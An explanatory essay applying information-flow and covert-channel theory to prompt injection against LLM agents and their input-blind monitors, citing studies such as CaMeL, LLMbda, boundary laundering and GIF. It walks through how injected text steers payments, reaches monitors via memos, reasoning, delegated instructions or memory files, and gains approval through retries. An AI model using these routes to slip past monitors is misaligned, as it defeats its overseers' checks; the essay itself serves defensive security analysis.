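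Cecchetti and colleagues describe two ways for an attacker to abuse a release, by affecting the data or by affecting the decision to release it. The same two questions apply to endorsement:

| | Can hidden text affect what becomes trusted? | Can it affect the decision to trust it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner reads first, input-blind monitor approves | yes, any part of the plan | yes, but only by changing the plan |
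| Planner writes the endorsement before reading | yes, the values it extracts | no, if the program endorses them unconditionally |
| Planner reads first, monitor reads the text too | yes, any part of the plan | yes, by changing the plan or persuading the monitor |

No row has "no" in both columns. For a context-dependent task, no row could, because the value has to come from the text. Garby and colleagues call the endorsement version of this standard "robust endorsement" and say they don't yet have a precise definition of it.

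Cecchetti and colleagues' transparent endorsement is a different rule that is easy to confuse with this one. It forbids endorsing a value that its supplier couldn't have seen. Their example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one" without being able to read Alice's bid. If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, Bob wins every time by the smallest possible margin. In an agent, the rule would reject a plan in which a stranger's text gets the agent to email out the user's private files, since the stranger had never seen them. It would allow the altered account number, because whoever altered the bill knew the number.

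Endorsements can also build on each other. In Garby and colleagues' system, an endorsement has no effect inside code that untrusted data has influenced, so injected code can't declare itself trusted. This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already removed the untrusted label. Claude Code's subagents carry a similar risk. Hidden text may have shaped a subagent's instructions, but once the monitor approves those instructions, it judges later actions against them.

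Garby and colleagues' remedy is to mark every endorsed value and refuse to endorse anything that already carries the mark. This rule would not have blocked any plan in their banking tests, because none needed a second endorsement. It would probably be much more restrictive for a coding agent that delegates constantly.

### A theorem checked by computer

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. They showed that if the inputs to two runs of an agent differ only in their untrusted parts, the trusted parts of the results have compatible probability distributions, meaning the distributions could become equal if the runs that never finished were to finish. When every run finishes, the distributions are already equal.

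Otherwise, the statistical distance Δ between the two distributions has a bound:

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that a run doesn't finish, either because it loops forever or because it stops at a policy violation. Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible trusted results. If 4% of runs fail to finish with one text and 2% with another, Δ is at most 0.03. Hidden text can therefore keep a run from finishing, but it can't otherwise change a trusted result.

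The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and it doesn't assume that the model behaves well. It also applies to the actual software that calls the model, which matters because guarantees often fail at the edge of what was analysed. In CaMeL, for example, the code that retries a failed plan sits outside the part that tracks information. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker could get all of it through repeated retries.

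The guarantee holds only if the developer labels every data source correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent deals with live websites and banks. The largest condition is that the plan endorses nothing. Once it does, the theorem that still applies guarantees only that endorsements can't be turned into leaks of secrets. It doesn't limit what an attacker can do to the endorsed value. A plan to pay the electricity bill has to endorse the account number, so the choice of who gets paid is no longer protected.

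### Two successes in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues then built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. The agent first practises on fake data, where every file contains the same placeholder sentence, so it can fix mistakes in its program before reading anything untrusted. It then writes the final program, including any endorsements, before the program accesses the real account.

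The experiment combined 16 user tasks with nine injections and ran each of the 144 pairs three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. The attack succeeded in two of them.

Much of that success comes from writing the program before reading the untrusted text. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the program written for the user's task never contains the call that the attacker needs. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, for example, the program has no transfer for an injection to exploit. No attack succeeded in any of the 873 runs of these pairs. An agent that reads first doesn't have this protection, because a hijacked planner can propose any call. An input-blind monitor would probably still catch many of the same attacks, since a transfer looks odd next to a request for a summary.

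The attacks succeeded in two of 423 runs on the other 47 pairs, which are the real test. That is still a very good result, but the sample is small. Even for the two models that resisted every attack, Garby and colleagues' 95% interval for the resistance rate on these pairs has a lower bound of 92.4%.

Both successful attacks came from GPT-5.2 on the same pair. The user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. This is nearly the same as the electricity bill example. Turning endorsement off blocks the attack, but it also blocks the legitimate payment, because the system can't tell the two payments apart. With Qwen3.7-plus, turning it off reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack from 36 of 48 to 30.

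| Agent, no attack | Model | Tasks completed, of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 36 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 |

Garby and colleagues present this as security with almost no loss of usefulness, while CaMeL loses half of its usefulness. The comparison somewhat favors their agent because it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its tool for scheduling a future payment checks that the amount is trusted but doesn't check the recipient. These looser rules probably explain some of the gap.

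The attack that got through is harder to dismiss as a flaw in one system. CaMeL's developers had seen the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks they were trying to stop. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of information-flow defences in general. They argue that the user's delegation justifies the endorsement, because a user who asks an agent to pay what a file says has chosen to trust the file. That explains why the software allows the payment, but a user who asks an agent to pay a bill has hardly agreed to pay someone who tampered with it.

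## By which routes can hidden text still reach the monitor?

Hidden text can reach an input-blind monitor through the plan and anything else the monitor receives that depends on what the planner has read. Most of these routes carry only a choice, such as which of eight accounts to pay. A few carry readable text, which is more worrying because it lets a stranger write to the monitor again.

### Lampson's confinement problem

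*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. The customer wants the service's output but doesn't want the data to reach the service's owner. Confining the service means preventing it from transmitting information to any program except its caller.

For an agent, the planner corresponds to the service, the hidden text to the data, and the monitor to the party that shouldn't receive it. One difference is that the owner in Lampson's problem wants the data and will do any decoding needed to get it, whereas a monitor isn't designed to decode anything. Faint signals that the owner could use, such as small delays, are therefore mostly harmless when the receiver is a monitor.

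Lampson listed seven possible leaks and sorted the channels they use into three kinds:

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | a file that the service writes and its owner reads later | a notes file that the monitor reads in a later session |
| Legitimate | the charge for the service, since its owner gets a copy of the bill | the plan itself |
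| Covert | the service's effect on how fast the computer runs | the number of steps, or a pattern of failures |

In one of Lampson's storage channels, a service sends its owner one bit by either holding a file open for writing or releasing it. The owner can test which it did if the computer stops anyone from reading a file while somebody else is writing to it. With two more files to keep sender and receiver in step, the service can send a stream of bits. Covert channels are usually noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets a message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the system, however small.

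Lampson set aside a different injury, that the service "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, although the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. Steering is an injury of this kind. If the account number on the electricity bill is false, the agent pays the wrong party, and the user finds out when the company asks for its money. So the theory of confinement can help limit what reaches the monitor, but it provides no way to make the plan correct.

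### Lampson's rules for a planner

Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is sufficient, but he called it "quite impractical", because even an innocuous request to the operating system can leak something. A totally isolated planner couldn't use tools or submit a plan, so a monitor would have nothing to review.

The transitivity rule is more useful. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. For an agent, this means treating a subagent as exposed to the hidden text if its instructions come from a planner that has read that text, even if the subagent never opens the page.

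Masking requires a program to let its caller determine everything it puts into legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admitted that letting customers set their own bills sounds absurd, but he compared it to a purchase order, where the customer computes the charge from the vendor's published specifications and the vendor can refuse the job. "Send 500 euros to this account" allows masking because the user supplies every value the payment needs. With "pay my latest electricity bill", the user determines the tool and the number of payments, and could also determine the wording of any memo. The payee and the amount must come from elsewhere, and if the bill is the only source, nobody can mask them.

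Under enforcement, the operating system makes covert channels match the caller's specification, for example by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. In an agent, the ordinary software that runs the tools and assembles the monitor's prompt would do this. It could replace every error message with the same sentence, or leave out each call's arrival time. Lampson expected enforcement to be resource-intensive, and suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

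### Which channels are hard to close

In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, according to Purdue University's lecture *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, quotes his view that closing covert channels, however, seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". To remove timing channels, each program would need a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, and it was unclear whether this could work when users also have a sense of time outside the system.

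For an input-blind monitor, the order of difficulty is roughly reversed. Timing is easy to deal with, because the monitor is a model that receives a prompt, and an engineer can leave the timestamps out. The legitimate channel is hard because the payment of an electricity bill has to depend on the bill, whereas a service's charge doesn't need to depend on the customer's private data, so a designer can fix it in advance.

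Closing one route can also open another. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975), an informal working note, describes an example involving a rule that Lipner recommended. The rule gives every new file the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read, which stops a program from writing secrets into a public file. But if less privileged programs can still detect that the files exist, the program can send a ten-bit message through the number of files it creates, from 0 to 1,023.

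Similarly, Claude Code makes the agent write out the path for certain bulk deletions. The monitor can then check the path, but if the file came from outside, a stranger may have chosen its name.

### A matrix for one bill

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a systematic way to search for such routes. The analyst draws up a table with a row for each attribute of anything that two processes share and a column for each operation the system offers, such as locking a file. Each attribute has its own row because one process may be able to see only whether a file is locked, while another can see only its size. The analyst writes M in a cell if the operation can modify the attribute and R if it can reference it, meaning that the attribute's value affects what the operation does.

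A row with both an M and an R is a candidate for a storage channel. For the channel to be real, Kemmerer requires that both parties have access to the attribute, that the sender can change it, that the receiver can detect the change, and that there is some way to start the exchange and keep it in order. A timing channel also needs a clock that both parties can consult and a sender who can alter how long the receiver waits.

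Some flows take more than one step. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a record of active users, which a second operation reads. The second operation never accesses the password file, but what it reads may depend on a password. Kemmerer therefore has the analyst add an indirect R for the password file to the second operation's column, and repeat the procedure until no new marks appear.

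This table applies the same method to "pay my latest electricity bill", with a column for each party instead of each operation. It assumes the planner reads the bill before planning. The monitor sees the request and every proposed call, including refused ones, but no tool outputs and no clock. An R in brackets is indirect.

| Attribute | Planner | Monitor | What can reach the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
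| Text of the bill | R | (R) | whatever the planner passes on |
| Tool choice | M | R | a choice from the list of tools |
| Payee | M | R | a choice of account, or words if the field takes a name |
| Amount | M | R | a number |
| Free-text memo | M | R | readable text |
| Order of steps | M | R | a choice of sequence |
| Number of steps | M | R | a count |
| Errors | M, R | (R) | signs of a failed call in what the planner does next |
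| Timing | M | none | nothing |
| Retries | M, R | R | how often the planner tried again, and what it changed |

The bracketed R in the first row follows from the rows below it. The planner reads the bill and sets the payee, and the monitor reads the payee. Any design that lets the agent take the payee from the bill and the monitor see the payee will have this mark.

Kemmerer ignores routes between processes that are allowed to communicate directly, and a planner is allowed to communicate with its monitor. The rows still count here because the hidden text's author is the real sender and isn't supposed to reach the monitor at all.

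He also observes that a storage or timing channel requires collusion between the two ends. A monitor doesn't collude, so nobody can send it a coded message in the number of steps. A stranger can still gain from the rows that carry choices, because the approved payment goes to the chosen payee, and the order and number of steps may make that payment look more ordinary or less so.

Every cell depends on how the product works. If the software adds a timestamp to each call, the timing row gets an R. If the monitor sees one action at a time, as Chrome's does, the rows for order and number of steps may lose their R. Kemmerer warns that a matrix built from an English description or a formal specification can't uncover every channel, so he recommends repeating the analysis on the code. People outside Google can't build even the English-description matrix for Chrome's monitor, because Google hasn't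 listed the metadata fields the monitor receives.

Even when the code is available, the method only raises confidence that the list of channels is complete; it can't guarantee it. Lampson had doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An agent that reads the web, runs shell commands and starts other agents is well beyond moderate complexity.

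### Routes that carry readable text

The isolation claim, that a stranger can't address the monitor, fails to the extent that free text gets through. Free text such as a memo can contain an argument, while an account number can at most be wrong.

The most obvious route is quotation. Planners copy outside text into arguments such as email bodies, search queries, file names and code comments, and the monitor reads these as part of the plan. Designers can't simply hide these arguments from the monitor, because it would then miss stolen data in the same fields.

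Persuasive text can't sway an exact string comparison, but it might sway a language model. *PlanGuard* (2026), a defence that compares an agent's actions with a plan made from the user's request alone, first checks for exact matches, then passes some mismatched arguments to a verifier that decides whether the difference is harmless. The verifier therefore interprets the arguments most likely to contain text written by a third party.

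The harm probably varies a lot between monitors, as it did between models in the peer-review tests. Copied text can also backfire on its author, because a payment memo containing arguments for its approval is very odd, and a competent monitor could treat it as evidence of an attack. A stranger who only changes the account number avoids this risk.

The planner's reasoning is a second route, if the monitor receives it. The hidden text doesn't need to contain a good argument, because a planner steered by that text can write one that fits the user's request. A filter that looks for phrases copied from the page would miss that argument. Claude Code's monitor doesn't receive the agent's prose, but Codex's monitor receives the agent's visible updates.

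Delegation creates a more serious problem, because it can put a stranger's words where an agent expects its user's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each running the dual-LLM defence CaMeL with no extra security policies. The user asked for a summary of some job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained an injection. A coordinating agent had the records summarized and included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which sends messages.

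CaMeL worked as designed for the first two agents, whose programs were the same with and without the injection. But the third agent treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection as a trusted instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

They then ran each of five models on 949 attacked tasks. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran CaMeL separately. All the remaining successes involved boundary laundering. When the software stopped instructions to another agent from depending on any tool output, the rate fell to 0.0%.

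The 0.2% comes to about nine attacks, all against GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are old models. The figure may well understate the danger of this route, because the injection tasks came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who wrote injections to target the boundary could probably do better.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the weakness is general. They consider agents arranged in a tree, where each agent treats the one above it as its user, and they assume that some request will lead an agent to fetch a value with one tool and use it in a call to another. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted values has a subagent, some request makes it pass such a value down as an instruction. If it has only a parent, some request makes the parent receive the value and send it back down in a second instruction. In both cases, untrusted text shapes an agent's instructions,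 however well each agent protects itself.

An input-blind monitor inside a subagent has the same weakness. Write U′ for the instructions that the planner gives the subagent, δ for the process that produces them, and P for the plan that the subagent proposes. Then

U′ = δ(U, X)

V = m(U′, P)

Now the hidden text X can affect the verdict V through the instructions as well as the plan, and I(X; V) can exceed I(X; P). The bound that still holds is weaker:

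I(X; V) ≤ I(X; U′, P)

Text that gets into U′ is worse than a persuasive memo because it changes what counts as authorized, without having to persuade the monitor. So it matters that Claude Code's monitor judges a delegated task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words.

Hidden text can also reach the monitor through the user. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output to the user, so a summary of a document may repeat an instruction hidden in it, and the user may act on it. If the user asks the agent to do what the summary suggests, the hidden instruction becomes part of U, with the user's real authority behind it.

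Stored memory is a slower route. In the first leak on Lampson's list, a service collects data and hands it to its owner when the owner calls. He concluded that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it can't keep information between calls. This was easy to arrange for the programs of 1973, but many people want an agent to remember things. Claude Code's monitor reads CLAUDE.md, the user's file of standing instructions. A planner that could edit such a file in one session could leave text there for the monitor to read in the next, after the page that prompted it was gone.

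Software that tracks where values came from can also lose track of a value's origin at a similar point. Garby and colleagues found that in CaMeL, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value count as trusted. Planners normally write emails and instructions by building sentences around outside values, so this flaw could affect ordinary tasks.

### What a skipped step reveals

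A plan can also convey information through something the agent didn't do. Suppose a user says "pay my electricity bill, and add the late fee if it's overdue", and the agent writes a program that adds the fee only if the bill contains the word "overdue". If the program pays without the fee, anyone who sees the program and the payment can infer that the bill wasn't overdue. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, because the program never copies the word.

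Implicit flows are easy for tracking software to miss. A simple tracker marks the fee setting as untrusted when the bill causes the program to change it. If the bill isn't overdue, the program skips the change and the setting stays marked as trusted, although the bill determined the outcome in both cases.

Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracker makes this mistake. In their example, the secret is whether an account balance exceeds some threshold. The program tests two conditions in a row, and whichever way the first one goes, it ends up with an exact copy of the answer in a variable still marked as public. J. S. Fenton described this pattern in 1974. Garby and colleagues' own language, LLMbda, stops the program when a line that depends on a secret would change something public. Whether the program stops can reveal up to one bit, but an attacker can't repeat the trick freely.

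A monitor that sees only the request and the plan doesn't rely on such marks. If a designer gave it notes showing whether each argument's value came from the user or from outside, a tracker with this flaw would sometimes label a value as the user's when an outsider had determined it.

Even with a perfect tracker, outside text can determine which branch of a prewritten program runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". The text can't add a branch, so the danger depends on what the existing branches do. A choice between paying with and without a late fee is much less dangerous than a choice between paying and deleting the account.

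### Errors and retries

Errors reveal information in much the same way as skipped steps. In an old example from Purdue University's lecture, someone tries to create a file with the same name as a secret file, and the failure reveals that the secret file exists. For agents, Tallam and Miller count an error that occurs only under a secret condition as a leak of one bit per run. They also describe a loop that fetches a web page a secret number of times, so that the site's access log records the number.

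Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but a program that can run again can leak more. In CaMeL, a secret can affect whether the policy checks block an attempt. The retry loop is untracked, so each new attempt starts with a clean record even though the last result helped shape it. If each attempt tests one binary digit of an account balance, ten attempts can reveal any whole number below 1,024.

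Hidden text can influence the planner through CaMeL's retry loop. If the text makes an attempt fail, the planner rewrites its program in response, and the tracker treats the new program as free of outside influence. The loop also passes error messages to the next attempt. A message that quotes the value it couldn't process would show the planner untrusted text it was never supposed to read. CaMeL's developers censor the messages to reduce this risk, but Garby and colleagues note that the censorship has no formal guarantee.

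### What a refusal gives the planner

Information also flows back from the monitor. If V₁ is the verdict on a first plan P₁, the planner's second attempt P₂ and its verdict V₂ are

P₂ = π(U, X, V₁)

V₂ = m(U, P₁, P₂)

The monitor still doesn't see X, but the planner now has some information about the monitor. A hijacked planner can also collude as the receiver of that information, whereas the monitor did not collude when it was the receiver.

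Designers of military networks faced a related problem with acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz's *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* describes a low-security computer that sends messages to a high-security one. The link is unreliable without acknowledgements, because the sender can't tell whether a message arrived, but the high-security computer can signal secrets back by varying when it sends each acknowledgement. The pump sits between the two computers and controls the stream of acknowledgements, which limits how fast secrets can leak this way but doesn't stop the leak entirely.

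A planner must be told when the monitor blocks its call, or it can't correct an honest mistake. But each refusal also reveals a little about which plans the monitor would accept for the request. A refusal with reasons reveals more, which helps both honest and hijacked planners. Chrome's monitor sends the planner feedback, while Claude Code usually sends a fixed message without an explanation, which seems safer against an attacker.

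A bare yes or no can still be valuable, as it was to the model that rewrote attacks in the AutoDojo tests. That model could keep trying. A planner in the middle of a task usually gets fewer attempts, but it may not need many. Suppose a monitor refuses each version of a steered plan with a probability of 90%, independently of the others:

| Attempts | Chance that the monitor approves at least one |
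| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 20 | 88% |

A monitor that refuses one payment to an unfamiliar account will probably refuse the next one too, so the table, which treats verdicts as independent, overstates the gain from trying small variations. A planner that learns from each refusal could still do better than chance. Claude Code's limits of three refusals in a row or 20 in total happen to match the table's last two rows, and reaching either limit brings in a human only if one is available.

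## How many bits of influence can a plan carry, and do bits measure harm?

A plan to pay an electricity bill can carry about 1,000 bits chosen by whoever wrote the bill, most of them in the memo field. But three bits can be enough to send the money to the wrong account. The number of bits measures how much hidden text can influence a plan, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the text can do.

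### Capacity

The channel in question runs from the hidden text X to the plan P, with the user's request U held fixed. Its capacity is the most information it can carry. Suppose the planner is deterministic, so that the same text always leads to the same plan, and suppose that changing the text can produce N different plans. Then

I(X; P) ≤ log₂ N

This holds because I(X; P) is the uncertainty about the plan minus the uncertainty that remains given the text. With a deterministic planner, no uncertainty remains, so I(X; P) equals the whole uncertainty about the plan. That uncertainty is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all N plans are equally likely.

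*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) studies the mirror image of this problem, in which a program reads a secret and produces a public output. In Smith's examples, the secret is a 32-bit number. A program that always outputs zero leaks nothing, while one that outputs the secret leaks all 32 bits. A program that outputs only the last five binary digits leaks 5 bits, because it has 2⁵ = 32 possible outputs.

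Smith also shows that some distribution of inputs reaches the limit by making every output equally likely. This matters for agents because I(X; P) depends on how often each text appears, which nobody knows when an attacker chooses the text. Capacity doesn't require knowing those frequencies, because it is the highest value of I(X; P) over all possible input distributions.

N is harder to find than to use, because nobody can run a planner on every text a stranger might write. But an engineer can count the plans that the tools' argument formats allow, which gives an upper bound on N. The bound is probably loose, since many of those plans would be hard to get out of any real planner.

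Real planners usually involve some randomness, and then the definition is

C = max I(X; P)

where the maximum is over all probability distributions for X. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that C is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which anyone can send information through a noisy channel with as few errors as they like. Early models of information flow in computers could say whether information flowed but not how fast. Millen (1987) connected them to Shannon's theory, which let analysts put a rate on a covert channel.

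The log₂ N bound still holds for a random planner, but it is looser. A planner that words its memos differently on every run produces many different plans even if the hidden text has no effect.

A noisy channel with a tiny capacity can still be useful to an attacker, because capacity measures the rate of reliable communication and a theft only has to work occasionally. Suppose the hidden text names one of eight accounts, and the planner follows it 1% of the time and otherwise asks the user whom to pay. The capacity is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 bits per plan. If 10,000 agents read the text, about 100 of them will still propose the payment its author wanted.

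### The electricity bill in bits

For "pay my latest electricity bill", each part of the plan has its own count:

| Part of the plan | Possible values | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payee, from a list of 8 accounts | 8 | 3 |
| Payee, as a free 18-digit account number | 10¹⁸ | about 60 |
| Amount in cents, up to 10,000 euros | 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| Order of four independent steps | 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 | 4.6 |
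| Memo of 140 characters | 95¹⁴⁰ | about 920 |

The memo's count assumes that each character is one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, which is about 6.6 bits per character. When the hidden text can set several parts independently, their bits add, because the numbers of possible values multiply. A free account number, a free amount and a free memo together carry about 1,000 bits. If the account must come from the list of eight and the user has fixed the memo, the total falls to about 23 bits.

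These totals are a poor measure of what a stranger could gain. The memo accounts for 92% of the 1,000 bits, and on many payments it only appears on a bank statement, though it may also be the one field with room for an argument aimed at the monitor. Most of the 60 bits in the account number are useless to a thief too. If 100 million of the possible numbers belong to real accounts, choosing among those takes only about 27 bits, and a thief who owns four accounts needs only two bits to choose among them.

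Even within the payment amount, the same number of bits can allow very different degrees of harm. An amount written as 0000.00 to 9999.99 euros has six digits, each carrying log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A stranger who controls the last digit can change the payment by at most nine cents, while one who controls the first can change it by up to 9,000 euros.

### Contamination

Capacity is a property of the channel as a whole. For the amount that actually flows, Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define contamination, which is the information somebody learns about untrusted inputs by observing the trusted inputs and outputs. With U as the trusted input, X as the untrusted one and P as the output that is meant to be trusted, it is

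contamination = I(X; P | U)

Conditioning on U leaves out whatever the user supplied. A plan for "send 500 euros to this account" contains an 18-digit number, but the user supplied it, so it adds no contamination.

Conditioning on the trusted input can also reveal flows that are invisible in the output alone. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program takes one trusted bit and one untrusted bit, both random, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Nobody can infer the untrusted bit from the output alone, but anyone who also knows the trusted bit can work it out, so the contamination is one bit.

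Clarkson and Schneider's formula for contamination is the formula for leaked secrets with "secret" replaced by "untrusted" and "public" by "trusted". They present this as a quantitative version of the duality that Biba found between secrecy and integrity. They also define program suppression, which measures how much information about the correct output is lost because of an attacker or a faulty program. This measure has no counterpart for secrets.

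Contamination and suppression give different results for the electricity bill. If the planner copies the account number from an unaltered bill, the plan is contaminated, because the number came from outside, but nothing about the correct payment is missing. If a stranger has altered the number, the plan is contaminated and the correct number is missing too. Suppression is therefore much closer to harm, but it is also much harder to measure, because it requires a specification of the correct output, which an input-blind monitor doesn't have for a context-dependent task.

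Measuring contamination in a single run might work slightly better than averaging it over many runs. Clarkson and Schneider suggest that a monitor could use the single-run measure to limit contamination as a program runs. For a planner that copies the account number from a bill, this measure is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that a bill names that account. If 99% of the bills a user receives from the company name its real account, an ordinary payment scores about 0.01 bits, while a payment to an account named on one bill in a thousand scores about 10 bits.

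A monitor could block the second payment on that basis, but it would need a record of how often each account appears. With that record, a rule that allows payments only to the usual account would block it too, with less mathematics. Both methods would also block the first honest bill from a new supplier, because the score measures how unusual an account is, not who owns it.

### Many plans from one agent

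An agent that works for months produces many plans. If each plan can take at most N forms, a series of k plans can take at most Nᵏ forms, and

I(X; P₁, …, Pₖ) ≤ log₂ Nᵏ = k log₂ N

A series of k plans carries at most k times the bound for one plan. With eight possible payees, a monthly payment carries at most 3 bits, so twelve payments carry at most 36. The bound also holds if the planner adjusts later plans after seeing the monitor's verdicts, because the verdicts don't add to the number of possible series.

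The true total is often lower than the sum over runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that shows the user whichever binary digits of an attacker's number the user chooses. If the user looks at the last digit in one run and the last two in the next, the runs carry one bit and two bits, but the total is two because the second run repeats a digit the user already had. Clarkson and Schneider calculate the exact total by updating the probabilities after every run and measuring only what is new. Similarly, an agent that pays one bill in three instalments to the same account has received 3 bits about the payee, although the sum is 9. If there is a new bill each month, each one can name a different account, so the full bound may apply.

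How the runs depend on the text also matters. Smith compares two kinds of yes-or-no test on a secret number. Twenty tests of the form "is it exactly this number?" can sort the possibilities into at most 21 groups, or about 4.4 bits, while twenty of the form "is it larger than this number?" can sort them into about a million groups, or 20 bits. Yet a single test of either kind has a capacity of one bit, which Smith sees as a difficulty for any attempt to calculate a whole system's leakage from that of its parts.

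### Undue influence in ordinary programs

Bits have proved useful in at least one similar problem. Clarkson and Schneider mention that Newsome, McCamant and Song used the same kind of measure for what they called influence. Newsome and colleagues' 2009 paper, *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, deals with attacks that take over a program by changing which instruction it runs next.

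Security tools detect these takeovers by marking all data from the network and everything computed from it, then raising an alarm if a marked value determines which instruction runs next. This produces many false alarms because ordinary programs often use network data to choose between a few routines.

Newsome and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no mark with a number. Their system translated the executed instructions into a logical formula and used an automated solver to count how many addresses the input could have produced. The count was exact in some cases and had narrow probabilistic bounds in others. Influence, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of this count. An input that picks one of eight routines has 3 bits of influence, while an input that can set a 32-bit address to any value has 32. This difference let them separate real attacks on commodity software from false alarms.

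The method works because the programmer wrote all eight routines, so any choice among them is presumably acceptable. An attacker wants to jump somewhere the programmer never intended, which usually takes much wider control over the address. Similarly, an agent can choose among eight accounts that the user has paid before with little risk, since a thief is unlikely to own one of them. Choosing among eight accounts that the planner collected from incoming email also carries at most 3 bits, but the thief could own all eight.

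### Measuring the flow inside a model

Counting plans considers only the text that goes into the planner and the plans that come out. *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the flow of information inside the language model, so that software can tell which parts of a prompt influenced a particular word of the output. It is meant as a finer alternative to labeling everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

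A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. GIF adds a little random noise E to the embeddings of a stretch of the prompt and aims to measure how much the next token Y reveals about that noise, which is the mutual information I(E; Y). If the noise barely changes the probabilities of the next token, the mutual information is small.

Computing I(E; Y) exactly would require averaging the model's output over every possible nudge, which is infeasible. Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel, a linear map with Gaussian noise, that responds to very small nudges in the same way. The information this channel carries has an exact formula:

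GIF(τ) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the variance of the nudges, and each λᵢ measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a nudge in one direction. The λᵢ come from the model's derivatives at the given prompt.

The central theorem, which Štorek and colleagues checked in Lean, is that this measure is "locally sound":

I(E; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. So for small enough nudges around one fixed prompt, GIF can understate the flow by at most this error. The proof assumes that the model is almost linear near that prompt.

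"Locally" is a serious restriction when an attacker writes the text, because replacing whole words and sentences moves the embeddings much further than a tiny nudge. The theorem doesn't limit the effect of a different text. An ordinary electricity bill might have almost no local effect on which tool the planner selects, while another text in its place could change the selection completely. The guarantee also covers only one token at a time, and a plan consists of many. GIF can therefore help explain a plan the model has already produced, but it can't supply N, the number of plans that hidden text could produce.

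In Štorek and colleagues' main example, an agent screens job applicants and recommends an unqualified one because of an instruction planted in the CV. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the prompt. These figures describe sensitivity to small changes, so they aren't comparable with the 60 bits in an account number, which come from counting possible values.

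The ranking of the figures seems more reliable than their size. The software instead estimates the sum of the λᵢ, which takes less compute, using random probes. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the most thorough setting gave scores that differed from the exact ones by about 36% overall. But the input tokens were ranked by influence almost exactly right (a rank correlation of 0.988), and the fastest setting did nearly as well.

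Štorek and colleagues therefore used rankings in their tests. In runs of six open-weight models on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, one for prompt injection and one for privacy leaks, they measured what share of the most influential tokens belonged to the injection or the private data. They then tested whether this share separated runs in which the agent broke the policy from runs in which it didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GIF scored 0.80 with the top five tokens and 0.91 with the top 50. GPT-5.5, asked to pick out the influential tokens, scored 0.73 and 0.87 at about nine times the cost.

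That is a strong result for finding the source of an action. It doesn't test whether the influence was harmful, because the scoring relied on labels showing which tokens were injected. A correct account number and an altered one must both strongly influence the payment, or the agent wouldn't be doing its job. Štorek and colleagues recognize this difficulty and add a language model that reads the most influential passages and decides whether to allow the action. It did about as well as the same model reading the entire record, or somewhat better, and on the two injection benchmarks it needed as little as 27% of the tokens. But this judge reads the hidden text, so it isn't input-blind.

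GIF detected one kind of harm that a pass-or-fail test missed. In one run, an injection contained an instruction to send a particular message to an outsider's address. The agent sent a different message to that address, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the recipient's address back to the injection.

### The Orange Book's speed limits

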